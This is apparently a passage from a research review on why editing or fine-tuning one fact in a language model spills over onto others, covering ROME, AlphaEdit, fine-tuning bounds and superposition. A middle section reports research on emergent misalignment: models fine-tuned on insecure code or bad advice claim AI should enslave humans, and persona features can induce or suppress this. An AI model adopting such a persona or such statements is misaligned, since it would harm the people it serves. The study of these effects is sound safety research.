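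Separating the two explanations requires looking at unrelated pairs of subjects. Crowding would increase their overlaps in small models, while coarser concepts would mainly increase the overlaps between related subjects. In GPT-2 Small, the twenty largest overlaps are all between subjects related in content. This is only weak evidence for coarser concepts, because an unrelated pair could have an overlap as high as 0.6 and still not make the top twenty.

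The trend across layers is equally ambiguous. Hu and colleagues found lower kurtosis in later layers and attribute this to later layers representing rarer, more meaningful features, which toy models put into superposition more readily. But later keys also contain more information about what a subject is, so the keys for two politicians or two motorcycles could overlap more simply because the subjects are alike.

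### A successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored

Changing a fact by editing one matrix doesn't necessarily show that the fact was stored in that matrix, or that any other facts that changed were stored beside it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the first inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used causal tracing to estimate how much each layer's MLP contributes to each fact. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. Their main score was the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, this score should be higher at layers where tracing finds a stronger effect.

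At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. ROME achieved an average of 99 percent of the possible rise at layer 6 and more than 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

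The researchers also tried to make the editing task more like tracing. In one variant, they added the noise used in causal tracing to the subject and edited the model to give the correct answer despite it. Tracing was most useful here, but it explained only about 3 percent more of the variation in edit success than the choice of layer did. The conclusion also held when they used a neighbourhood score instead of edit success. So editing a fact in the layer where tracing locates it doesn't appear to protect neighbouring facts.

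Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the model gathers in others, because every layer adds to the same running total. Many layers could supply a fact, even if only some normally do. They found this puzzling, since rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it. It is less puzzling given a 2026 finding by Shone and Dunlap, who moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. If a vector that means "Rome" is readable wherever it enters, an editor could add it at many layers.

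Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe a more general way in which an intervention can mislead. Researchers often replace part of a network's activations, along one direction, with the corresponding part from another input. This can change the output as expected by activating a dormant pathway that the network doesn't use for this purpose, yet researchers tend to conclude from such a change that the network uses that direction.

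A network with three neurons illustrates the problem. For an input x, their activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second activation plus the third. The output doesn't depend on the first neuron, and the second is always zero, so in normal use x affects the output only through the third.

1. With x = 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With x = 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5.
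2. Now run the network with x = 1, but replace the part of the activations that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the part from the x = 5 run. This adds 2 to each of the first two activations, giving (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5.

The intervention works perfectly without changing the neuron that normally carries x. It reads information from a neuron that has no effect and writes it into one that is usually inactive.

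Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in factual recall and connect it to rank-one edits like ROME's. They propose that it explains why edits can succeed in places other than where tracing locates the fact. An edit can produce a new answer through a pathway that the model never used to produce the old one.

This limits what spillover can show. The whitened overlap depends only on the keys in a layer, so one can calculate it even for a layer that contributes nothing to either fact. A high value means that the layer represents the two subjects similarly, which it can do without storing the two facts together. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, so larger models may differ, but the formula for p is the same in any model.

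### What clean neurons would mean for edits

The dispute in late 2026 over whether neurons have clear functions bears directly on edits, because ROME's key is a list of neuron activations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. That vector is the neuron's column in the second matrix, which ROME edits.

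A ROME edit changes nearly all of these columns at once. The column of neuron i gains aᵢ · δ, where aᵢ is the i-th entry of

a = C⁻¹kₑ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

After the Louvre edit, each neuron therefore carries a small positive or negative amount of the same change toward Rome. The whitened overlap with another fact is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by that fact's activation:

p = Σ aᵢ · kⱼᵢ

Here kⱼᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the other fact's key. One can therefore break an overlap down into the neurons that produce it. The overlap reflects shared meaning if the largest terms come from neurons with a function that fits both subjects, and crowding if they come from neurons whose functions for the two subjects are unrelated.

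The new findings suggest that shared meaning would usually explain the spillover. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations. Counted this way, about 90 percent had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and only 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to mix concepts began with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Shone and Dunlap rarely found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once, and they also found that the neurons behind a fact generally represent concepts related to it.

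One of their examples shows how hard it is to recognize crowding from a list of damaged facts. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the model names the author of the fourth Gospel and when it names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Editing this neuron's column to change one fact could affect the other. The damage would look arbitrary, even though the neuron has a single function, adding "John".

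The same example weakens an argument for superposition based on neuron counts. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out that Gemma-2 2B has about 230,000 neurons but was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so each neuron must help store several facts. That is very likely true, but the facts needn't be unrelated. Twenty neurons that are each either on or off have more than a million combinations, enough to distinguish a million subjects even if each neuron represents only one property.

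Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that favours crowding. They taught two Gemma-2 models 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, and then erased facts by setting weights to zero. They chose the weights either by neuron, removing each selected neuron's whole column, or by using the features of a sparse autoencoder. The models answered 60 to 65 percent of unrelated questions correctly after erasure by feature, but only 19 to 20 percent after erasure by neuron.

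This result is what we would expect if neurons mix unrelated facts and sparse autoencoder features separate them. But the two methods didn't remove equal amounts, and Chen and colleagues credit part of the better locality to the fact that erasure by feature changes fewer places. Removing a neuron that does one job for many facts would also damage all of them, even without superposition. The result is good evidence that deleting whole neurons is a crude way to erase a fact, but weaker evidence that superposition is the reason.

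Chen and colleagues also found neurons much harder to interpret than features, which seems to contradict Shone and Dunlap's 2026 findings, but the methods differ. Chen and colleagues had a language model predict when a unit would activate, while Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron contributes to the output. The automated description of the "John" neuron's activations doesn't mention John at all. Arora and colleagues, who traced circuits, found neurons no less sparse than features.

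How far the neuron findings apply to keys is also uncertain. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in these groups to zero raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9 percent. They conclude that strong activations matter most and are the easiest to describe, but accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

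ROME's key includes all the weak activations, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions in which keys are usually small. Activations that hardly affect the model's predictions could therefore make up a sizeable part of p. Even if every neuron has a clear function when strongly active, an edit may spread through weak activity that nobody has explained.

inneratom-ai raise another doubt. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens by kind. Grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. They hadn't yet checked the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Cammarata reports similar neurons in models without experts, but most editing experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are older and have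 a simpler type of neuron.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Depending on its cause, spillover should respond differently to width, retraining, word order and the size of the value change. One could vary all four in small models trained on invented facts, where it is possible to check every fact after every edit.

Each invented person would have a random name and a list of attributes, such as a city, a profession and a language. Some pairs would share several attributes and others none. The training text would state every fact in two ways, with the relation before the name and with the relation after it. The experimenter would train several models at each of several MLP widths, starting each model from different random weights. Ideally, the experimenter would vary the width of the residual stream separately, because crowding among keys can occur without crowding among values,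 and vice versa.

After each edit, the experimenter would record p and the change in the answer for every other fact. Four comparisons would then follow.

- **Width.** For people with nothing in common, crowding predicts that the typical overlap falls roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of neurons. Going from 256 to 1,024 neurons would halve it, from about 0.06 to 0.03. The overlap between people with shared attributes should fall less if shared meaning causes it.
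- **Retraining.** Suppose the overlap for each pair is the sum of a part s that depends on the facts and a part u that depends on the random start. If u is independent between runs and equally variable in each, the correlation between two runs' overlaps is Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(u)). A correlation of 0.9 would mean that only a tenth of the variation came from arbitrary packing. This calculation should include only pairs of different people, because a person's own facts can have an overlap of 1 in every run.
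- **Word order.** If broad keys are to blame, a person's other facts should survive more often when the relation comes before the name. The benefit should be about the same at every width.
- **Size of the value change.** The experimenter would replace δ with a fraction of it, find the smallest fraction that still changes the target fact, and count the damage again. The keys and their overlaps stay fixed, so any improvement must come from the smaller value.

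The spillover would be good evidence of superposition if editing a fact about one person damaged facts about unrelated people, if the affected pairs of people differed from run to run, and if the damage shrank as the layers widened. Takahashi and colleagues varied depth but not width, and Nishi and colleagues used only 24 dimensions, so neither experiment can provide this evidence.

Large models are too expensive to retrain for such a test, but part of it is possible without retraining. One could edit a few hundred facts in Llama 3.1 8B, break each overlap down by neuron, and check whether the neurons with the largest terms have a function that fits both subjects. The test would need to include facts whose answers stayed the same, because a shared neuron explains damage only if it is more common among the facts whose answers changed.

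## Does fine-tuning spill over for the same reason?

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new examples, can also change answers that have nothing to do with those examples. Overlap explains part of this, as it does for edits. In fine-tuning, though, the overlap is between gradients over all the weights instead of keys in one layer, and plain gradient descent doesn't correct for it. Overlap doesn't explain well why the unrelated answers change in a particular direction. When examples of bad code turn a model hostile on unrelated subjects, a better explanation is that the model already had a general representation of bad behavior, which the training strengthened.

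### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's outputs on other inputs. Suppose the output is a single number (the theorem also covers longer outputs), and let g(x) be its gradient with respect to the weights for input x. With squared error, gradient descent changes the weights by a linear combination of the training examples' gradients. The set of all such combinations is the fine-tuning tangent space, T.

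The tangent-space overlap, γ, measures how much a movement within T disturbs some other population of inputs:

γ² = min E[ (g(x) · v)² ]

The average E runs over inputs x from the other population, and the minimum runs over all directions v in T that have length 1. In words, γ is the smallest typical change in the other outputs that one unit of weight movement within T can cause. The theorem gives this bound:

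½ E[ (f′(x) − f(x))² ] ≥ c · (γ · r / σ)²

- f(x) and f′(x) are the outputs before and after fine-tuning, so the left side measures the spillover.
- r is the total distance between the model's original outputs on the training examples and the outputs that training demands.
- σ is the most that one unit of weight movement can change the training outputs, taken together.
- c is a positive constant that is the same for every model.

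For a linear model, gradient descent keeps the weight change inside T. The weights have to move by at least r/σ to change the training outputs by r, and each unit of movement inside T changes the other outputs by at least γ. The other outputs therefore change by at least γr/σ, which proves the bound.

In other models, the gradients change as the weights move, so the theorem assumes that they change slowly and that r is small enough for training to finish before they have changed much. It also assumes squared error, far fewer examples than weights, clearly distinct training gradients, and gradient descent that fits the examples exactly.

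Fine-tuning can disturb other outputs even if the weights barely move, because the bound doesn't shrink with the size of the movement. Suppose every gradient in a model were 100 times as large. The weights would need to move only a hundredth as far, but each unit of movement would disturb the other outputs 100 times as much. γ and σ would both grow by a factor of 100 and cancel, leaving the bound unchanged. A penalty on weight movement therefore helps only if it changes the direction of the movement or stops the model from fully learning the new examples.

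Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear regression, a two-layer network, and a single attention layer followed by an MLP. They trained each model on inputs from two populations, A and B, then changed the targets for 8 to 100 examples from A and fine-tuned on those. Each population lay close to a six-dimensional subspace, and they varied how many directions the two subspaces shared. With 32 examples, the average squared change on B in the attention model rose from 0.006 when the subspaces shared no directions to 0.149 when they shared all six. In the linear model, it rose from 0.003 to 0.156. Penalizing weight movement kept the attention model's weights much closer to their starting point, but large overlap still led to large spillover.

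Another of their experiments is less informative because it made B's inputs larger to move them further from A's. In a linear model, doubling an input doubles any change that fine-tuning makes to its output, so spillover had to grow. The researchers take that growth as evidence that closeness between inputs can't explain spillover.

The paper acknowledges that its explanation still needs testing on real language models, which normally train with cross-entropy rather than squared error. It is also unclear how close to constant their gradients stay. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a proof that transformers can behave this way under certain conditions when trained with suitable prompts, but its own method adds a penalty to encourage this behavior. The number of examples is probably a bigger problem. Because γ is a minimum over T and each new example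 can only enlarge T, adding examples can lower γ but never raise it. With thousands of examples, γ may be close to zero even if the actual spillover is large.

### Gradient descent and ROME on the same matrix

The theorem fits the key-value picture closely if the model is a single matrix, W. (This comparison isn't in the paper.) Suppose gradient descent trains W to return a new value for the key kₑ, using squared error on that pair alone. Every step adds a column times the row kₑᵀ, and training ends at

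W′ = W + δkₑᵀ / (kₑᵀkₑ)

The value at another key, kⱼ, therefore moves by q · δ, where

q = kₑᵀkⱼ / kₑᵀkₑ

This raw overlap is p without the whitening. For a single edited key, the theorem's (γr/σ)² is exactly the squared length of δ times the average of q² over the other keys.

Of all the matrices that return the new value, gradient descent finds the one closest to W. ROME instead finds the one that minimizes the total squared movement of the values at all the keys in C. The two results can be far apart. In the earlier example with the keys (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), editing the first key has these effects:

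| | Gradient descent | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Change at (3, −1) | 0.8δ | −0.2δ |
| Change at (3, 0) | 0.9δ | 0.4δ |
| Squared spillover, in units of δ's squared length | 1.45 | 0.2 |
| Size of the weight change, in units of δ's length | 0.32 | 0.61 |

ROME moves the weights almost twice as far as gradient descent but causes only about a seventh of the squared spillover, because the row it adds isn't a multiple of kₑ and its update therefore lies outside T. The bound limits gradient descent, but not every method of making the same edit. Gradient descent causes spillover even when the layer has room for every key. If the layer stored only (3, 1) and (3, −1), editing one value by gradient descent would still move the other by 0.8δ, while ROME would cause no spillover. Spillover from plain fine-tuning is therefore even weaker evidence of superposition than spillover from ROME.

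The comparison may also help explain why GradSim, the gradient similarity measure that Qin and colleagues proposed, didn't predict unwanted changes. Gradient similarity predicts the effect of a small gradient step, but Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on edits by ROME and MEMIT, which correct for how the keys are distributed. A fair test would use edits made by gradient descent.

### When bad code makes a model malicious

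Some of the most surprising spillover affects a model's behavior rather than its factual answers. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

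The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found such answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions but only 6 percent on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

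Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, attribute the effect to superposition. They suppose that fine-tuning on insecure code pushes activations along the direction of a feature for such code, d₁. The strength of another feature, with direction d₂, then changes by

Δf₂ = α (d₂ · d₁)

where α is the size of the push. If d₂ represents something harmful and points partly the same way as d₁, training on insecure code strengthens it too. But the formula holds whether the directions overlap through crowding or shared meaning, so it can't show that superposition is the cause.

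The researchers measured the overlap using sparse autoencoders for five open models. In each model, they selected the 100 features that correlated most with insecure code, with secure code and with toxic text. They then compared the code features with the toxic ones by averaging the cosine similarities of the closest matches. In Gemma-2 2B, the similarity to toxic features was 0.209 for insecure code and 0.047 for secure code.

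Gemma-2 2B's hidden states have 2,304 dimensions. Among 100 random directions in a space that size, the one closest to any given direction has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.05 with it. The secure-code features are therefore about as close to the toxic features as chance would predict, while the insecure-code features have a cosine similarity about four times as high.

If this closeness causes emergent misalignment, models with higher similarity should misbehave more. The table shows how many misaligned answers the models gave after each kind of fine-tuning. None gave any before fine-tuning.

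| Model | Similarity, insecure code to toxic text | Misaligned answers, insecure code | Misaligned answers, secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 81 | 11 |

Similarity and misaligned answers fall together across the three Gemma models, which Minegishi and colleagues describe as a strong correlation. But this is based on only three data points, and the models also differ in size. Llama has the highest similarity of any model tested but gives fewer misaligned answers than three of the others. Across all five models, the correlation is 0.03.

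Comparing datasets within one model gives somewhat better support. In Gemma-2 2B, incorrect health, career and legal advice had similarities of 0.254 to 0.280 and led to 297 to 419 misaligned answers, both higher than for insecure code. However, the pattern across model sizes didn't hold for advice. After training on incorrect health advice, the 9B model gave 546 misaligned answers, compared with 297 for the 2B model.

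### Crowding or a common meaning?

Minegishi and colleagues' explanation for why the features are close supports meaning more than crowding. They suggest that people often discuss insecure code in informal forums, where the language is also more likely to be toxic, and that training places features that occur together near one another. In all five models, insecure-code features were also closer to toxic features than secure-code features were, and this consistency again counts against crowding.

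The method for selecting features could also have contributed to the similarity. The researchers followed each code sample with a request to classify it as insecure or secure, and recorded the activations at the end of that request. Some of the selected features may therefore represent the model's classification of something as bad, which would resemble features for toxic text. Any feature that appeared on both lists would also raise the average, because its similarity to itself is 1. Fifteen such features out of 100 would raise an average of 0.05 to about 0.19.

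Closeness to toxic features is useful for choosing which training samples to remove, whatever causes that closeness. Minegishi and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the samples closest to toxic features, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. The number of misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57 (34.5 percent), compared with 84 after removing a random half. With Gemma-2 9B, it fell from 62 to 27, compared with 53 after random removal.

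The filter probably did more than remove insecure code. If that were all it did, the model should have become worse at predicting insecure code than it did after random removal. But its perplexity on such code (a measure of prediction error) was 1.760 after filtering and 1.766 after random removal. The check is not very sensitive, though, because secure and insecure programs share most of their text. Filtering with a language model as judge worked almost as well, leaving 59 misaligned answers, even though the judge's instructions listed categories such as violence and sexual content that have little to do with insecure code.

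The researchers call their evidence "primarily correlational". They haven't moved two features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changes. Doing so would test whether closeness matters, but not whether features are close because of crowding or because they share a meaning.

### A persona that the model already had

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, offer a competing explanation that does not depend on accidental overlap. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens a malicious character because this makes such outputs more likely and so reduces the training error. That character also behaves badly on other subjects.

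The researchers looked for such characters in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder that had about 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their activity on 44 test questions rose after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. They then tested each of the top 1,000 by adding its direction to the original model's activations. The ten that caused the most misalignment included several for sarcasm or satire. The strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

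This is better causal evidence than a similarity between directions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Amplifying a single feature in an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

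On this account, emergent misalignment resembles the damage that an edit with a broad key does to other facts about the same subject. A persona feature affects answers on every subject, and giving the model more dimensions wouldn't prevent this spillover.

Nadaf tested whether general gradient overlap could explain the effect instead, by measuring how much the first step of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code raised it, with a cosine of 0.019 between the training step and the gradient of that difference. But ordinary harmless chat had a cosine of 0.023, while a random direction had about 0.000003. Gradients from any real text evidently overlap with gradients for misaligned answers, so this overlap can't explain why only some data makes a model malicious. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning on bad data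 from four fields led to misaligned answers in 26.9 percent of cases, compared with 1.0 percent for harmless data of the same size and variety. The theorem's bound couldn't have predicted this difference either, because it concerns only the size of the change in outputs, not its direction.

Nadaf next identified a small set of persona directions before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, after describing the speaker first as dangerously reckless and then as careful, and computed the directions from the difference in hidden states. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of answers.

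These results are good evidence that the model already had the structure that fine-tuning used. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad behavior in the training examples. The model may have lost its ability to portray any bad character, which would prevent misalignment without showing how misalignment normally spreads. The model was also an imperfect test case, because insecure code led to slightly less misalignment (1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers) than the same code with an educational purpose (4.5 to 8.0 percent), the reverse of the contrast in the original experiments.

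Some evidence suggests that overlap between prompts also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that when the activations for training and test prompts occupied more similar subspaces, fine-tuning tended to shift them more similarly. The activations before fine-tuning also helped predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. Either explanation could account for this, since two prompts that activate the same persona would also have overlapping activations.

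The effect may be less stable than these mechanisms suggest. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1 percent with 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly fast recovery depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the lengths matched, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark paper from November 2026, still describes the reason for such broad generalization as contested.

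### How far a surprising text spreads

Ordinary facts are easier to study because researchers can track a single word. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained language models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each containing one of twelve keywords (colors, places, jobs or foods). One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, a model also gave vermilion as a color of sand, polluted water and human skin.

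The researchers call this priming and measure it with

S = average of P′(w) / P(w)

where w is the keyword, P and P′ are its probabilities before and after training, and the average runs over unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". A score of 1 means no change on average.

Of the eight properties the researchers measured before training, the best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its new context. Texts in which the keyword had a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, and texts in which it was more likely caused very little. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. It also appeared among the 110 texts for each keyword, which all used the same test prompts, so it can't be explained simply by rare words having more room to rise. Training on a text three times, once every 20 steps, was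 enough to produce the pattern. It was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, so most of it comes from the changed weights.

Priming was also much weaker on prompts about other themes, so a text about a color mostly affected other questions about colors. ROME edits show nearly the opposite pattern, damaging facts about the same subject far more than facts with the same relation. One possible reason is that ROME writes at the subject's name, while ordinary training adjusts the weights using every token that helps predict the keyword. Those tokens include words such as "color", which would have similar keys in any question about a color.

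The theorem offers a partial explanation for the role of surprise, since the bound grows with the square of the change that training requires. A keyword that starts at a probability of 0.00001 requires a much larger change than one that starts at 0.1. If this explanation were complete, priming should increase as the model memorizes the text. Sun and colleagues found that priming and memorization rose together over the first five training steps in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama. They write that the mechanism "still eludes" them.

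There is evidence that a keyword's surprisingness helps cause priming and doesn't just predict it. Researchers expanded the 48 texts that caused the most priming, introducing the odd claim through intermediate steps so that the keyword was less surprising. This reduced the median priming score by 75 percent in PaLM 2 and by about 50 percent in Gemma and Llama, and PaLM 2 still learned the original text. The expanded versions were also longer, but simply rewording the originals reduced priming less.

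A second remedy was to discard the largest weight updates. Discarding the top 8 percent and keeping the rest reduced PaLM 2's median priming score by 96 percent, while the model still memorized the text and predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Keeping only the top 15 percent preserved both the memorization and the priming. A model can therefore learn the same sentence through different sets of weight changes, some of which cause much less priming than others.

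## Can an edit be made without spillover?

Over thousands of edits, even the best recent editors damage much of what they should leave unchanged, though some do far better than ROME. An edit changes another fact's value by p · δ, so an editor can limit the damage by reducing either the overlap p or the value change δ. Comparing these remedies tests whether overlap is the main problem. If it is, keeping an edit away from other facts' keys should prevent most of the damage, but if the value changes are too large, limiting their size should work almost as well.

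### Projecting an edit away from stored keys

The best-known attempt to remove the overlap comes from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*. Their method adapts MEMIT as follows:

1. Estimate C from 100,000 Wikipedia keys, as ROME does.
2. Find the eigenvectors of C. These are perpendicular directions in the space of keys, and the eigenvalue of each direction measures how much the stored keys use it.
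3. Discard every direction whose eigenvalue exceeds a small threshold (0.01 in the paper). The matrix P then projects any key onto the remaining directions.
4. Allow only updates of the form ΔP. If a key lies entirely in the discarded directions, Pk = 0 and its value stays the same.
5. Drop MEMIT's penalty on changes to stored facts, since the projection should already protect them. Minimize the error on the new facts, plus a penalty on changes at the keys of earlier edits and a penalty λ on the size of the update.

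For one edit with no earlier ones, the solution simplifies to

W′ = W + δ(Pkₑ)ᵀ / (λ + kₑᵀPkₑ)

For a single edit, the change at another key kⱼ, as a share of the change at the edited key kₑ, is kₑᵀPkⱼ / kₑᵀPkₑ. This is the whitened overlap with the projection P in place of C⁻¹. The penalty λ doesn't appear in the ratio because it shrinks every change by the same factor.

GPT-J's keys have 16,384 dimensions, and 100,000 keys from ordinary text will almost certainly span all of them. No direction is then perpendicular to every key, so an exact projection would reduce every update to zero. The threshold avoids this by treating little-used directions as unused, but each edit then changes the stored values slightly.

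In the earlier example with the keys (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), C is diag(27, 2), so neither direction is free. With a threshold of 5, the editor discards the first direction and keeps the second. If it then changes the first fact by exactly δ, the third fact stays the same but the second moves by −δ. ROME would move the third by 0.4δ and the second by −0.2δ. The third fact can no longer be edited, because its key lies entirely in the discarded direction.

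ROME already minimizes the total squared change at the keys in C, so no exact edit could achieve a lower total. A projection can only shift the damage to other facts or weaken the edit. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the edit is weakened most when the edited key lies largely in crowded directions.

### Projection or size penalty?

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit installed 98.9 percent of the new facts and had a CounterFact neighbourhood score of 67.9 percent, while MEMIT installed 65.7 percent and had a neighbourhood score of 51.6 percent. The unedited model's neighbourhood score was 89.5 percent, so AlphaEdit still lost more than 21 points. The paper's proof that stored facts stay unchanged holds only for an exact null space (the set of directions that no stored key uses).

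The projection may have had little to do with the improvement. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that only a few dozen directions exceed the threshold in Llama 3 8B Instruct, so P is almost the identity matrix. This alone proves little, because keys could have most of their length in those few directions. But switching off the projection also barely changed the scores over most of the range of λ, while raising λ from 0.00001 to 10 greatly improved all of them. After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit's neighbourhood score was 73.3 percent. A plain size penalty, with the same protection for earlier edits but no projection, scored 72.2 percent and installed just as many facts.

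When Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold so that the projection removed more directions, the neighbourhood score rose, as the overlap account predicts, but many more edits failed on both the original prompts and paraphrases. The crowded directions evidently also carry information that identifies the edited subject.

A size penalty may help because keys overlap, even though these results seem to favour size over overlap. Suppose an editor has already changed a fact with the key (1, 0) and now has to change one with the key (1, 0.1) without disturbing the first. The update can use only the second coordinate, where the new key is just 0.1, so the weight change has to be ten times as large as δ. The overlap between the two keys thus forces a large update, which would move a third fact with the key (0, 1) by 10δ. A size penalty prevents such an update but leaves the edit incomplete.

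Spillover also depends on which weights change. Yang and colleagues' method, FisherEdit, penalizes changes to a weight more heavily if the model's predictions are sensitive to it, which they estimate from 1,000 exam questions. This raised the neighbourhood score from 72.2 percent with the plain penalty to 75.7 percent, still far below the score of an unedited model.

### Long runs of edits

Making many edits in sequence often damages a model slowly at first and then suddenly. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) notes that Gupta and colleagues described this pattern in 2024 as gradual and eventually catastrophic forgetting.

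Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. After 5,000, each of their four models preferred the new object to the old one for only 48 to 49 percent of the edits, which is about chance. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on the MMLU knowledge test had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. But GPT-J's edit success had returned to 97.8 percent, and the researchers leave open whether the model really recovered.

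Liu, Liu and Li (2026) used a stricter test in *BetaEdit* that required the new object to be the model's top answer. They made edits one at a time, and all three methods in the table protected the keys of earlier edits. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact edits that succeeded.

| Model | Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 |
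| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | MEMIT | 97.0 | 85.3 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | BetaEdit | 98.0 | 90.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-J | BetaEdit | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

AlphaEdit dropped the penalty on changes to stored facts, and BetaEdit restores it. BetaEdit also recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits to cover the keys of earlier edits. MEMIT has no projection but outlasted AlphaEdit in Llama and Qwen, perhaps because it penalizes changes at stored keys. This supports the overlap account, though AlphaEdit outlasted MEMIT in GPT-J. AlphaEdit's 95.9 percent in GPT-J after 5,000 edits casts doubt on the collapse that Suresh and Hariharan measured in that model.

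Even BetaEdit caused heavy spillover. In the 10,000-edit test, Llama gave the stored answer to 21.8 percent of prompts about unrelated facts before editing and to 10.2 percent afterwards.

Better evidence for overlap comes from varying the token at which the edit is made. Liu, Liu and Li compared edits at the subject's last token, the usual choice, with edits at the prompt's last token, which is often a word such as "is" whose keys are likely to be similar across many prompts. With earlier edits protected, 300 edits in Llama succeeded 96.8 percent of the time at the subject's last token and 54.7 percent at the prompt's. After 2,000 edits, the rates were 95.6 percent and zero. The value changes may also have differed between the two positions, so overlap may not be the whole explanation.

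Even edits at the subject needed earlier keys to be protected. Without that protection, their success rate fell from 79.7 percent after 300 edits to zero after 2,000. Protecting earlier keys also slows the growth of the weights. Liu, Liu and Li tried to slow this growth with smaller updates, or by protecting randomly chosen keys instead of the ones already edited. Both helped somewhat but made edits less successful. A smaller update therefore isn't enough by itself, and it helps to avoid the particular keys that earlier edits used.

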